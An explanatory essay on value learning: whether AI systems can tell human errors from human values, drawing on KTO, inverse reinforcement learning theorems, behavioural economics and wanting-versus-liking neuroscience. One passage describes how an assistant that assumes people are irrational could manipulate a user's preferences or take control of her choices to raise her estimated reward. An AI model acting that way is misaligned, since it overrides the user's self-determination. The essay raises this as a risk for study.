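Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky developed to describe choices between gambles, holds that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. In its best-known form, with the median values from their experiments, the felt value of money is:

value of gaining x = x^0.88

value of losing x = −2.25 × x^0.88

If we set aside how people perceive probabilities, someone with these values will refuse to risk $100 on a coin toss unless she stands to win about $251. A learner that ignored prospect theory would infer that losing $100 is as bad for her as winning $251 is good. It is unclear whether the learner should correct this. The 2.25 belongs in her reward function if losing money really hurts her that much, but it is an error if she dreads losses beforehand and gets over them quickly.

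*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) uses prospect theory to train language models. The method assumes that people experience a model's replies as gains and losses, and it trains the model to maximise the value they feel, without trying to remove the bias that prospect theory describes. Raters only have to mark single replies as good or bad, not compare them.

For each reply, the training program calculates r, the logarithm of how much likelier the new model is to give that reply than the original model was. The reference point, z₀, is the average of r over the replies the new model might give. The value of a reply is then:

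good reply: λ_D × logistic(β × (r − z₀))

bad reply: λ_U × logistic(β × (z₀ − r))

In these formulas, β sets how quickly the curve flattens, not how reliable a rater is. The two λ terms set how much good and bad replies count. Both are 1 by default, which leaves out loss aversion, the best-known part of prospect theory. Ethayarajh and colleagues found that it was generally best to give good replies 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. Giving good replies more weight is the opposite of loss aversion, but they suggest that tasks such as preventing toxic replies may need more weight on bad ones.

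KTO matched or outperformed direct preference optimisation on models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. On one set of maths problems, a model scored 53.5% after KTO and 40.0% after direct preference optimisation. Removing KTO's reference point lowered the maths score by 4 points, and replacing its curve with a straight line cut the score on another reasoning test from 52.6% to 6.1%.

These results show that the curve is useful for training, but they are weak evidence that it describes the raters, since a maths score doesn't measure what anyone felt. The flat ends of the curve may help simply by protecting the model from mislabelled data. If a rater has marked a reply as good but the model assigns it a very low probability, the reply has almost no effect on training. This may also prevent the model from learning good replies that are difficult. Ethayarajh and colleagues conclude that no single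 method of this kind is best in every setting.

### When the model of error is wrong

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan altered one part of simulated people's planning at a time, such as how far ahead they looked or how optimistic they were. Assuming that these people made only random errors could be worse than ignoring their behaviour. A model with the right kind of error but the wrong strength often did better than one that assumed only random errors.

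Some errors even made people's preferences easier to infer, if the learner knew about the errors. In a driving simulation, drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever they cared about. When they planned only three steps ahead, those who cared most about speed swung off the road to overtake. Watching the three-step planners removed about half of the learner's uncertainty about which of four reward functions a driver had, while watching the seven-step planners removed almost none. Errors can also show how strong a preference is. A perfectly rational woman who preferred cake even slightly would eat it every evening, so her choices would show which dessert she prefers but not by how much.

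Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) asked in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* how accurate a model of human error has to be. They showed that even a nearly perfect model can fail in the worst case, because when actions vary continuously, as in steering, one can always construct a hypothetical person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts yet whose inferred rewards are badly wrong. But this person departs from the model only at the exact actions in the data, which real people are unlikely to do.

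However, Hong and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the expected squared error in the inferred rewards is at most a constant times the error in the model of behaviour, so a better model guarantees a tighter limit. The main condition is roughly that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, a higher reward for chocolate never makes her switch to vanilla. The limit can be very loose. If the designer misjudges how much people discount each further step into the future, it includes the factor 1/((1 − assumed discount factor) × (1 − true discount factor)), which is 1,000 when the assumed discount factor is 0.99 and the true one is 0.9.

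In practice the errors were much milder. Ten people played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and they often crashed because they misjudged gravity. The researchers trained a program to imitate their combined play. They then gave the learner a series of models of the players, ranging from a near-perfect player to the imitation. Its estimate of where the players wanted to land improved steadily as the model became more realistic. The researchers could measure the improvement because they knew where the pad was, but nobody has a similar way to check an inferred preference about dessert.

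A designer who doesn't know which error to assume might try to learn it from data. Shah and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the planner for twelve kinds of simulated people, who moved around grids with rewards on some squares. They then measured how much of the available reward a system would collect by acting on what it had inferred.

| How the neural network got its planner | Average share of the available reward |
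|---|---|
| Assumed perfect rationality | 67% |
| Assumed noisy rationality | 80% |
| Learned from tasks with known rewards | 90% |
| Started from perfect rationality, then learned | 86% |
| Learned with no starting assumption | 3% |

Shah and colleagues concluded that learning the planner helps, but that the neural network's inaccuracy reduces the reward by more than learning increases it. When the person was perfectly rational, an exact planner collected 98% of the reward and the learned planners collected 86% to 87%. The full results are more favorable to learning. Averaged over all twelve kinds of people, the exact planner collected only 72%, because it did very badly with some of those who made random mistakes.

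The last row of the table is the most worrying. With no starting assumption, the network predicted a perfectly rational person's moves in new grids better than any other method, at 72% against 64% for the next best. Yet it learned almost nothing about what the person wanted, because many combinations of rewards and errors fit the same behaviour.

### People who are still learning

Some choices that look like errors are experiments. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) consider a viewer who tries several genres of film before she discovers that she likes thrillers best. A recommender that assumes she already knew her tastes will misread her early choices.

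What the recommender can learn depends on how she explores. If her average loss from not picking the best film shrinks towards zero over time, the recommender can find her favourite genre by copying her latest choice, but no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of how much she values the others. Once she watches almost nothing but thrillers, her choices may provide little evidence of whether she prefers comedies to horror. If she instead follows the choice rule, and her estimates of how much she likes each genre become accurate over time, she keeps watching some of everything. The recommender can then form increasingly accurate estimates of her true rewards by averaging her choices, assuming it knows β and the scale of the rewards.

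Early choices can skew the average for a while. If the woman in the dessert example ate cake on 20 of her first 40 evenings, while trying things out, and on 53 of the next 60, her total is still 73. The estimate from all 100 evenings puts cake ahead by 1, while the estimate from the last 60 puts it ahead by 2.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that a person's real tastes stay fixed while she discovers them. If a kitchen assistant changed her tastes, their method would therefore treat the change as her discovering tastes she already had.

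### Correcting biased ratings

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, model error in RLHF by giving each comparison its own β. A language model acts as a judge. It reads the prompt, the two replies and the rater's choice, and estimates the probability D that a cognitive bias affected the choice. The formula for β is:

β = logistic(k × (θ − D))

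The threshold θ is the value of D at which β equals one half, and k sets how sharply β falls as D rises past θ. With θ = 0.5 and k = 10, for example, a comparison with D = 0.1 gets a β of 0.98 and counts almost fully, while one with D = 0.9 gets a β of 0.02 and hardly counts.

The judge assesses the reply a rater chose, so a rater who avoids a common error keeps her influence. In an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, people read about Linda, an outspoken former philosophy student who cares about social justice. Most said she was more likely to be a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement than to be a bank teller. This is impossible, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. A rater who answers correctly should receive a high β, even though the question misleads most people.

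Horter and colleagues tested the method mainly on CogBias, a dataset of about 29,000 test cases covering 29 biases after exclusions. They turned each case into a choice between a correct answer and a biased one. They used simulated rather than human raters, and three quarters of the labels marked the biased answer as better. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train a language model, Mistral-7B.

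The resulting model gave the correct answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% for the same model without any of this training. Training with a fixed β lowered the figure to about 1.7%. The experiments also varied the share of biased labels.

| Biased labels for each correct label | Fixed β | Separate β for each comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 83% |
| 3 | 2% | 68% |
| 5 | 2% | 54% |

The collapse under a fixed β follows from the choice rule. If three out of four labels favour the biased answer, the reward model scores it higher, and the language model learns to give the higher-scoring answer. Changing a fixed β changes only the size of the gap between the scores. If β can differ between labels, the correct answer scores higher when its label has more than three times the β of each biased label, or more than five times if there are five biased labels for every correct one. The method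 therefore needs a judge that can tell the two kinds of label apart.

The method helped more with biases that the judge recognised more accurately, with a correlation of 0.84 between the judge's accuracy and the improvement. Compared with a fixed β, the method improved accuracy by over 80 percentage points for the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four that the judge recognised less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 annotated examples of each bias to reverse the judge's scores where they consistently pointed the wrong way, so the judge had some help from known answers.

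The method also improved a second language model, Qwen3-8B, from 45.8% to 60.0%. It barely changed Mistral's score on a general test of truthfulness. On a smaller dataset of 205 questions, the method reached 49.2%, compared with 9% to 10% with a fixed β. The 49.2% score was about 8 points higher than the untrained model's, but the test set had only 21 questions, so this difference could be due to chance.

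Every question in these tests has a correct answer, or at least one labelled least biased in the dataset, and most questions of value don't. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, and say they do it only where decades of psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence in Linda's case, because the wrong answer violates probability theory. But we have no comparable theory of how much a woman should care about tomorrow when she chooses her dessert. Training will discount her choices on the 73 evenings if the judge treats cake as a sign of present bias, or her morning answers if it assumes that people say "fruit" in the morning because it sounds respectable.

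## Why can behaviour alone not separate error from value?

Observing more of the woman's choices would not settle whether she errs in the evening or in the morning. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a person's behaviour fits every possible reward function, even if the learner knows what that person would do in every situation.

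### Every reward function fits

Armstrong and Mindermann start with a policy, a rule that gives a person's action in each situation she could face. A planner turns a reward function into a policy:

policy = planner(reward function)

A learner can observe only the policy and must infer both terms on the right. To make this as easy as possible, Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows the whole policy and how the world responds to each action. It can therefore predict the woman's actions perfectly and would learn nothing by watching her for longer.

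They prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that policy. A planner that ignores rewards and always produces that policy is enough to prove this. If the woman eats cake every evening, such a planner would have her eat cake whether she loved it, hated it or didn't care.

Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three "degenerate" explanations, which fit any behaviour at all. For a woman who always eats cake, they are:

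| Planner | Reward for cake | Reward for fruit | Her errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores rewards and always eats cake | 0 | 0 | None, because nothing matters to her |
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | None, because she wants whatever she does |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | One every evening |

An assistant that believed she picks the highest reward would serve her cake, and one that believed she picks the lowest would serve her fruit. One that believed nothing matters to her would have no reason to serve either. A sensible explanation is that she sometimes makes mistakes, but her behaviour doesn't support it over the other three.

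This matters for an AI system that acts on what it infers. Regret measures how much worse the system does than the best it could have done by the person's true reward function. Suppose that rewards run from −1 to 1 and that an assistant must serve one of two desserts. The worst possible regret is 2, from serving a dessert worth −1 when the other was worth 1. Always serving cake risks a regret of 2. Tossing a coin limits the expected regret to 1, half the maximum, and no other strategy does better. Armstrong and Mindermann use a more general result by Everitt and co-authors, which shows that whatever a system does, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the worst possible. Since every reward function fits the woman's behaviour, the assistant can't use her behaviour to rule that one out.

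This is a worst case and doesn't mean a large loss is likely. A designer can reasonably dismiss the idea that the woman hates cake and eats it every evening by mistake, but he didn't learn from her choices that the idea is absurd.

The problem is also more serious than the ambiguity Ng and Russell recognised, which remains even when the learner knows the planner. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which compares IRL with methods from economics, calls the inference ill-posed because of that ambiguity. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), even when the planner is known, "shaping" can change the rewards without changing behaviour. For example, we could add a bonus for entering the kitchen and an equivalent penalty for leaving it, and the woman would behave exactly as before. Watching someone act optimally in enough different environments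 can remove much of this ambiguity, but not the ambiguity about the planner, because the theorem already assumes complete knowledge of her behaviour.

### Simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem whenever they fit a curve to data, since infinitely many curves pass through the same points. They usually prefer a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether a learner could do the same, and measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

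Applying an explanation's planner to its reward function gives the policy, so the explanation can't be much simpler than the policy. But the degenerate explanations are hardly more complex than the policy. A programmer can write the one in which the woman wants whatever she does by taking the policy, giving a reward of 1 for following it and 0 for anything else, and adding an instruction to pick the highest reward. The degenerate explanations are therefore among the simplest available.

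Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate values from their opposites. We can take any explanation of the woman's behaviour, reverse the sign of every reward, and have the planner reverse the signs again before it acts. The two changes cancel, so the new explanation predicts the same behaviour, and written as a program it is only a few instructions longer.

This part of the argument is only semi-formal, because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. One could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character and all the others are very long. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a "reasonable" language, in which operations such as reversing a sign are short, but acknowledge that defining "reasonable" is an open problem.

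In the usual version of this approach, each extra bit of length halves an explanation's initial probability, so an explanation only ten bits longer starts out about 1,000 times less likely. A language in which the reversed explanation was ten bits longer would therefore strongly favour the woman's real values. However, another language could make the reversed explanation shorter, so the result would depend on which language the designer chose.

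Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones. They argue that it would have to record the exact size of every bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and a full explanation would have to cover why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements about what is rational also vary between cultures and individuals, so choosing one adds information that is not in the policy. These arguments are plausible, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on them, because a preference for simplicity would not select the sensible explanation even if it were exactly as simple as the degenerate ones.

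Other measures of complexity have similar problems. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't help. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would exclude the three explanations in the table, but not mixtures of them. For example, the woman might eat by reflex on weekdays and, at weekends, want whatever she eats.

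A learner therefore needs assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and compare the need for them to David Hume's argument that no "ought" follows from an "is" alone.

### The 73 evenings again

This problem arises even with ordinary explanations. In the model of present bias, cake gives the woman 4 units of pleasure and causes 6 units of later harm, which she gives too little weight in the evening. But if the later harm is only 3 and she gives it full weight (b = 1), cake is worth 4 − 3 = 1 to her. She would eat it on the same 73 evenings, but apart from random slips she would be making no error. A dietitian can tell the designer how much sleep she loses, but whether that loss counts as 3 or 6 depends on how much she cares about sleep.

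Her morning orders would separate these two explanations. She would order cake on 27 mornings out of 100 if she has present bias and on 73 if she doesn't. Suppose she orders it on 27. The designer can now reject the explanation in which she makes no error, but a third explanation fits both records. In the morning, when she isn't hungry, she may imagine only half the pleasure that cake will give her. Cake then seems worth 0.5 × 4 − 3 = −1, which also gives 27 mornings.

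| Explanation | Pleasure | Later harm | Evenings with cake | Mornings ordering cake | Better for her |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| She underrates the future in the evening | 4 | 6 | 73 | 27 | Fruit, by 2 |
| She makes no systematic error | 4 | 3 | 73 | 73 | Cake, by 1 |
| She underrates pleasure in the morning | 4 | 3 | 73 | 27 | Cake, by 1 |

The morning orders establish that she is inconsistent, but not whether her morning or evening self has authority over her dessert.

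The same ambiguity makes manipulation hard to detect. A kitchen assistant that leads her to eat more cake may have changed what she values or overridden a preference that hasn't changed. Armstrong and Mindermann show that both explanations can fit everything she does. They add that a system that assumes people are irrational has a reason to interfere. If the assistant believes she often fails to get what she wants, it can increase her estimated reward by taking control of her choices. Mental integrity and self-determination might count against taking control, but their formalism cannot represent either.

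### Restricting the hypotheses

Nobody believes most of these explanations, so a designer could exclude them in advance. Armstrong and Mindermann are open to this. They consider noisy rationality too strong an assumption and simplicity too weak, and hope that a few modest assumptions between the two would make it possible to learn the rest from data. Shah and colleagues found that some assumptions are necessary, because their neural network learned almost nothing about what people wanted when it started with none.

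The designer risks excluding the true explanation. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) and *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) examine which false assumptions a learner can make and still infer rewards that recommend the right behaviour. A learner that assumes people act optimally can fail if they depart from optimality in any way. A learner that uses the choice rule can safely have the wrong β, because that changes only the size of cake's lead. But none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or a wrong account of how the world responds to actions. This is a strict test, and Hong and colleagues found that modest errors often did modest damage. Still, the designer doesn't know how much the woman discounts the future.

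Collecting more data doesn't correct a false assumption. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a person who acts on a reward function slightly different from her own, and concludes that no number of demonstrations removes the resulting bias. The designer may not notice the error, because a learner with the wrong model of decisions still arrives at a well-defined reward function, though not necessarily the person's own (*Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions*, 2025).

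*Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, warns that inferred rewards can absorb beliefs and constraints that the model leaves out. Someone who drives to work because she doesn't know about the bus would appear to enjoy driving. The model's rule for how rewards lead to choices is also a questionable default for people still discovering their tastes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a learner could follow this rule exactly only if she estimated her own rewards perfectly.

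### More kinds of evidence

A designer could also combine what the woman eats with what she says, regrets and pays for. Armstrong and Mindermann's example of a poker player, Alice, shows what this can achieve. Alice has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. Two reward functions that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and expect to lose because he is playing so confidently.

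In practice, we could find out whether Alice wants Bob or money. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests watching how she responds to Bob's flirting, what she tells her closest friends, and what she does if she glimpses his cards. But we would interpret this behaviour using assumptions about how people flirt and confide. It is logically possible for someone to want Bob and behave, in every situation, exactly like someone who wants money. We ignore this possibility because no human we know of is like that.

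What people say is also behaviour, so the theorem applies to statements as well as choices. Combining the two can still help, because weaker assumptions may be enough when several kinds of evidence agree. But they may not be enough in the dessert example. If the woman says at breakfast that she regrets last night's cake, her regret is consistent with present bias, but also with her having forgotten how good the cake was.

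The theorem covers only what someone does, so it doesn't rule out separating error from value using evidence about how she reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give two programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both call in this hand, but the code shows that only the first Alice wants money. This reading assumes that the variables mean what their names suggest, and nothing in a human brain is labelled in this way.

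### Experiments

A system could intervene to see how a person reacts, instead of only watching. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies simulated users who repeatedly choose among options, each with a fixed chance of a good result. If the options were restaurants, an observer would see where a user eats but not how good the meals are.

Suppose a user recognises every good meal but remembers half of the bad ones as good. If two restaurants serve good meals 50% and 80% of the time, she will think they do so 75% and 90% of the time. She therefore behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose restaurants really are that good, and an observer can't tell the two users apart by watching them. When Biechy and colleagues simulated a fixed bias of this general kind, classifiers trained on users' choices did no better than chance. This bias is fairly harmless, however,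 because the better restaurant still seems better.

Confirmation bias can do more damage. In this version, the more confident a user is in a restaurant, the more likely she is to dismiss a bad meal there, so she may stay with a worse restaurant forever. In one simulation, biased users had lost 17 times as much as unbiased ones after 1,000 choices.

The observer can detect this bias by arranging a run of bad meals, after which an unbiased user gives up on the restaurant and a biased one keeps going back. When the observer also forced users to keep eating there, it could reliably tell the two types apart in 16 rounds. When users could choose freely, this took 27 rounds but imposed fewer bad meals on the unbiased ones. Biechy and colleagues prove that arranging bad meals can't reveal a bias that makes someone sometimes fail to notice good meals but never mistake a bad one for a good one.

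They did not test the method on people. They also acknowledge that 16 failures in a row would drive real users away, and say that fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem would still apply to a practical version, because a policy already includes what someone would do after 16 bad meals. The experiment works because the model allows only two types of user, both of which want good meals. A woman who keeps going back to her cousin's restaurant may notice every bad meal but go out of loyalty.

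### Borrowing people's own assumptions

People infer one another's preferences all the time. They often agree that someone is angry, or that drinking has impaired a friend's judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that people must therefore share assumptions that they did not learn from observation alone. Evans and colleagues recorded something like this agreement when 120 people rated explanations of the walks past the donut shop.

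In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong proposes extracting these assumptions and giving them to the learner. He describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". A system that had learned how people interpret each other could apply this to everyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't provide anyone else's. He also argues that these assumptions are part of what defines human values, so no complete set of values exists independently of them.

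Readers who discussed the proposal with Armstrong objected that it is no easier than the original problem, because a system would also have to infer how a person interprets others, and the same theorem applies. He agreed, but said the problem could still be solved. He suggested looking inside the mind. When people imagine a situation, they label some outcomes as better than others, and he treats these labels as the raw material of preferences.

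One reader replied that it isn't obvious which labels are a person's own. If the woman imagines how her sister feels about cake, her brain presumably represents her sister's labels as well as her own. The reader also doubted that neuroscientists could identify such labels within ten years, and Armstrong admitted that this use of neuroscience was close to science fiction for the moment. The reader still considered the approach the most promising one for value learning.

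Copying people's assumptions would also copy their mistakes and disagreements. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, so the results could depend on whose assumptions the system extracted. The approach is most useful where people agree, as they mostly do about drunkenness. They may disagree about whether someone who enjoys cake in the evening and regrets it in the morning is weak-willed or too hard on herself.

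### Idealised preferences

Another reader objected that a system shouldn't act on his current view of what someone values, because he might be badly informed or confused. He would rather rely on what he would conclude with much more information and reflection. This appeals to idealised preferences, which Gabriel also considered.

*Preference purification and the inner rational agent* (Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden, 2016) examines behavioural welfare economics, which assesses how well off people are when their choices are inconsistent. The field's usual method is preference purification, in which the economist treats inconsistencies as mistakes and tries to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them.

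Bleichrodt and co-authors, for example, consider a doctor treating an unconscious patient who once answered a survey about medical risks. The doctor fits prospect theory to the patient's inconsistent answers, removes the loss aversion and the distorted weighting of probabilities, and chooses a treatment based on the preferences that remain. This closely resembles the correction of human error in value learning.

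Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are uncontroversial. If two companies sell the same electricity, a customer who chooses the more expensive tariff has made a mistake. But many inconsistent choices can't be judged by such a clear standard. In one experiment, people who had been given a coffee mug wanted a median of $7.12 to sell it, while people choosing between the mug and money valued it at $3.12. The difference seems irrational, but we can't tell from it which price is wrong. In another experiment, workers choosing snacks for delivery a week later were more likely to pick unhealthy ones if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier, even when the delivery time was the same. We can't tell from their choices whether an apple or a chocolate bar was the right one.

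According to Infante and colleagues, purification treats a person as an "inner rational agent" trapped in a psychological shell that distorts its decisions. They doubt that this agent exists. To test the idea, they imagine Joe, who chooses cake or fruit depending on which the cafeteria displays more prominently, and SuperReasoner, who has Joe's feelings but also complete information, unlimited reasoning ability and perfect self-control.

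SuperReasoner knows exactly how much he would enjoy the cake and what it would do to his health. But he may not be able to work out by reasoning how to weigh the two. If he can't, he makes no reasoning error when he follows his inclination, which still depends on the display. Removing Joe's errors would then reveal no stable preference, because he never had one.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman replied that we can sometimes identify a person's real preference without assuming an inner agent. If Joe generally cares about his health and deeply regrets his sugar binges, then health matters more to him than sweets. In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden answer that Joe may also value small pleasures and spontaneity. He regrets the cake when he is in front of the mirror, but in the cafeteria he might equally regret having brought too little money to buy it. Asking Joe which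 regret reflects his true self doesn't settle the matter, because his answer may depend on where he is when asked.

Hausman is right about some cases, such as a person who wants to stop bingeing in every mood and setting. A designer has good reason to treat that person's binges as errors. But the woman in the dessert example may be more like Joe. Dropping the inner agent and defining her idealised preference as whatever would make her attitudes consistent would not determine which dessert she ideally prefers, because she could become consistent by always choosing fruit or by always choosing cake.

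Infante and colleagues suggest a more modest approach, in which an analyst adjusts inconsistent data to fit a useful model without claiming to have discovered the person's hidden preference. A designer could likewise choose a value of b and say openly that he chose it. He would then have to defend it as a decision about how to treat her, and could no longer claim that she really wants fruit.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

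Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI alignment, applied idealisation to humanity as a whole in his 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition. An AI system would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed. The proposal would allow for moral progress, since it doesn't treat people's present opinions as final.

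But a system can't predict what the woman would want without her errors until it has classified some of her dispositions as errors. If it models her with perfect self-control, she may follow her morning plans every evening, whereas if it models her with a vivid memory of every dessert she has enjoyed, she may order cake in the morning. Yudkowsky wanted people to be extrapolated in the way they wish to be, but those wishes can depend on the setting, as Joe's do.

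Not acting when the results conflict is sensible for large, irreversible changes. It is less useful to an assistant choosing a dessert, because serving nothing is also a choice, and she might not want that.

Armstrong has a related worry about relying on values after reflection. He wants to consider people's wishes about their own preferences, and shares the fear that acting only on present preferences could prevent moral improvement. But he is reluctant to discard any preference completely, so he would give a very low weight to those that reflection would usually overrule. Under his approach, the woman's evening wish for cake would keep some weight, and someone would have to decide how much.

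## Should a value learner follow wanting, liking or approval?

The woman may eat cake because she expects to enjoy it, or because seeing it gives her an urge to eat it. Her choice looks the same either way. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem covers only what people do, so evidence about how motivation works might still help. Much of this evidence comes from the neuroscientists Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson, who separate liking, the pleasure of having a thing, from wanting, its motivational pull. Some AI researchers add approval, a person's considered judgement that a desire or act fits her goals or self-image. The woman might like cake, want it and still disapprove of eating it.

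### How wanting and liking come apart

Researchers measure liking by watching facial reactions to taste. *Dissecting components of reward* (Berridge, Robinson and Aldridge, 2009) explains that rats, apes and human babies all lick their lips or stick out their tongues rhythmically when they taste something sweet, and gape when they taste something bitter. Researchers measure wanting by whether an animal approaches food, how much it eats and how hard it works for more.

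Many neuroscientists used to think that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, produced pleasure. In *What is the role of dopamine in reward*, Berridge and Robinson (1998) tested this by destroying up to 99% of the dopamine in the relevant parts of rats' brains. Rats with this kind of damage will starve next to a pile of food unless someone feeds them, even though they can still walk, chew and swallow. But the rats in the experiment reacted normally to sugar and to bitter quinine, and could still learn to dislike a taste. Berridge and Robinson concluded that rats need dopamine to want food but not to like it.

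Amphetamine, which raises dopamine, makes rats want sugar more without making them like it more. In one experiment that Berridge and colleagues describe, injecting amphetamine into the nucleus accumbens, a region deep in the brain, increased rats' desire for sugar only while a cue for sugar was present. If people respond similarly, the woman may choose cake more often when it is on the counter than when it is in a cupboard, even if she would enjoy it equally. A learner that ignored the cue would infer that she values cake more.

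Opioids can increase liking, but only in a few small areas of the brain. In one spot of about a cubic millimetre in the nucleus accumbens, an opioid drug doubled or tripled rats' liking reactions to sugar. Almost everywhere else in the nucleus accumbens, it made them eat more without liking the food more. In *Liking, Wanting, and the Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction*, Berridge and Robinson describe the brain systems for wanting as large and robust, and those for liking as smaller and fragile. They explain addiction as excessive amplification of wanting. For example, some crack cocaine users search the floor for white granules that they know are not cocaine.

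Wanting doesn't have to come from remembered pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught rats that when a metal lever appeared, a salt solution three times as strong as seawater would squirt into their mouths. The rats learned to turn away from the lever. The researchers then gave them injections that imitated the signals of salt deficiency, a state these rats had never experienced. The next day, the rats approached the lever the first time it appeared and sniffed and nibbled it, although they had always found such strong salt disgusting. They became no keener on a lever that predicted sugar or one that predicted nothing.

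A learner that inferred a fixed reward function from the rats' earlier behaviour would have predicted that they would avoid the lever. To predict their behaviour correctly, it would need a reward function that depends on the state of the body. Over 80% of the rats also showed some liking reactions to the lever, and they liked the salt when they tasted it again, so this isn't a clear case of wanting without liking. Their wanting was a good guide to something they needed and would enjoy, even though they had no experience from which to learn this.

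*Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* notes that food is also more pleasant to a hungry person, which makes it more plausible that the woman underrates cake in the morning.

### Do the findings apply to people?

According to the review *Reconceptualizing anhedonia*, changing dopamine levels does not reliably change liking in humans either. *Dopaminergic and opioidergic regulation during anticipation and consumption of social and nonsocial rewards* (Korb, Götzendorfer and colleagues, 2020) tested this by giving 131 healthy volunteers a dopamine blocker, an opioid blocker or a placebo. The volunteers squeezed a handle to earn chocolate-flavoured milk or gentle strokes on the forearm, and rated how much they wanted and liked each reward. Sensors recorded activity in the muscles they used to smile and frown.

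People on the dopamine blocker squeezed about 7% less hard for milk than people on the placebo, and those on the opioid blocker squeezed about 8% less hard. Only the opioid blocker seemed to change how people smiled while receiving a reward. People on the placebo smiled more at rewards they liked more, while people on the opioid blocker smiled less at them. This fits the animal research, but the evidence is weak. The result was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, although a Bayesian analysis supported it. The two drug groups also did not differ significantly from each other.

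Neither drug changed people's ratings of wanting or liking. A value learner that relied on these ratings would have missed the drop in effort. Korb and colleagues acknowledge that they used a fairly low dose of the dopamine blocker and had too few participants to detect small effects, so the drugs may have changed the ratings slightly.

Korb and colleagues compare the distinction between wanting and liking to one associated with Daniel Kahneman. Decision utility is the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, and experienced utility is the pleasure or displeasure the outcome brings. The woman's 73 evenings of cake show the cake's decision utility, but they show its experienced utility only to the extent that she chooses what she will enjoy. Decision utility is broader than wanting in Berridge and Robinson's sense, because an outcome can influence her choices through a plan she follows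 without feeling any urge.

In *Liking versus Wanting*, an unpublished draft, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argues that this wanting is a goal or intention. People often form goals by imagining their options and noticing how good each one seems, but he thinks a cue can also create a goal directly. He gives the example of playing another round of solitaire after deciding to stop, although he is bored and doesn't expect to enjoy winning. Similarly, an addict may make elaborate plans to get a drug that he doesn't expect to enjoy. If he can't inject it, he will snort it, which suggests that he has a goal and is not just repeating a habit.

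Carruthers also cites older cases in which people could press a button to stimulate an area deep in their brains. Some pressed it almost continually but showed little sign of enjoyment, and mainly reported an urge to press it again. If Carruthers is right about wanting, careful planning is weaker evidence of value than it seems. A learner that follows resource-rational analysis, and so gives more weight to decisions people have thought about for longer, might infer from the addict's planning that he values the drug highly.

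The salt experiment is a problem for this account. Carruthers thinks cues create goals because the brain has stored the value of earlier rewards, but the rats had never found strong salt rewarding. He relies partly on other experiments, in which rats kept working for a food that would now disgust them until they had tasted it again, whereas the salt-deprived rats changed their behaviour without tasting anything. Approaching a cue and working for food may depend on different processes, so a single account of wanting may not cover both.

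### Learning three reward functions

In 2018, a team at an AI safety research camp proposed that a value learner should infer separate reward functions for liking, wanting and approval. A household robot, for example, would record people's facial expressions or give them questionnaires to learn what they like. It would apply inverse reinforcement learning to their choices to learn what they want, and ask them to score each possible state of the living room to learn what they approve of. It would then rescale and combine the results.

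The team gave an example of every combination of liking, wanting and approval. People like and want chocolate but may disapprove of eating it. They enjoy and approve of many hobbies that they rarely get round to, and they approve of work that they neither like nor want to do. These examples are good evidence that the three can differ, but they don't establish that a robot can measure them separately.

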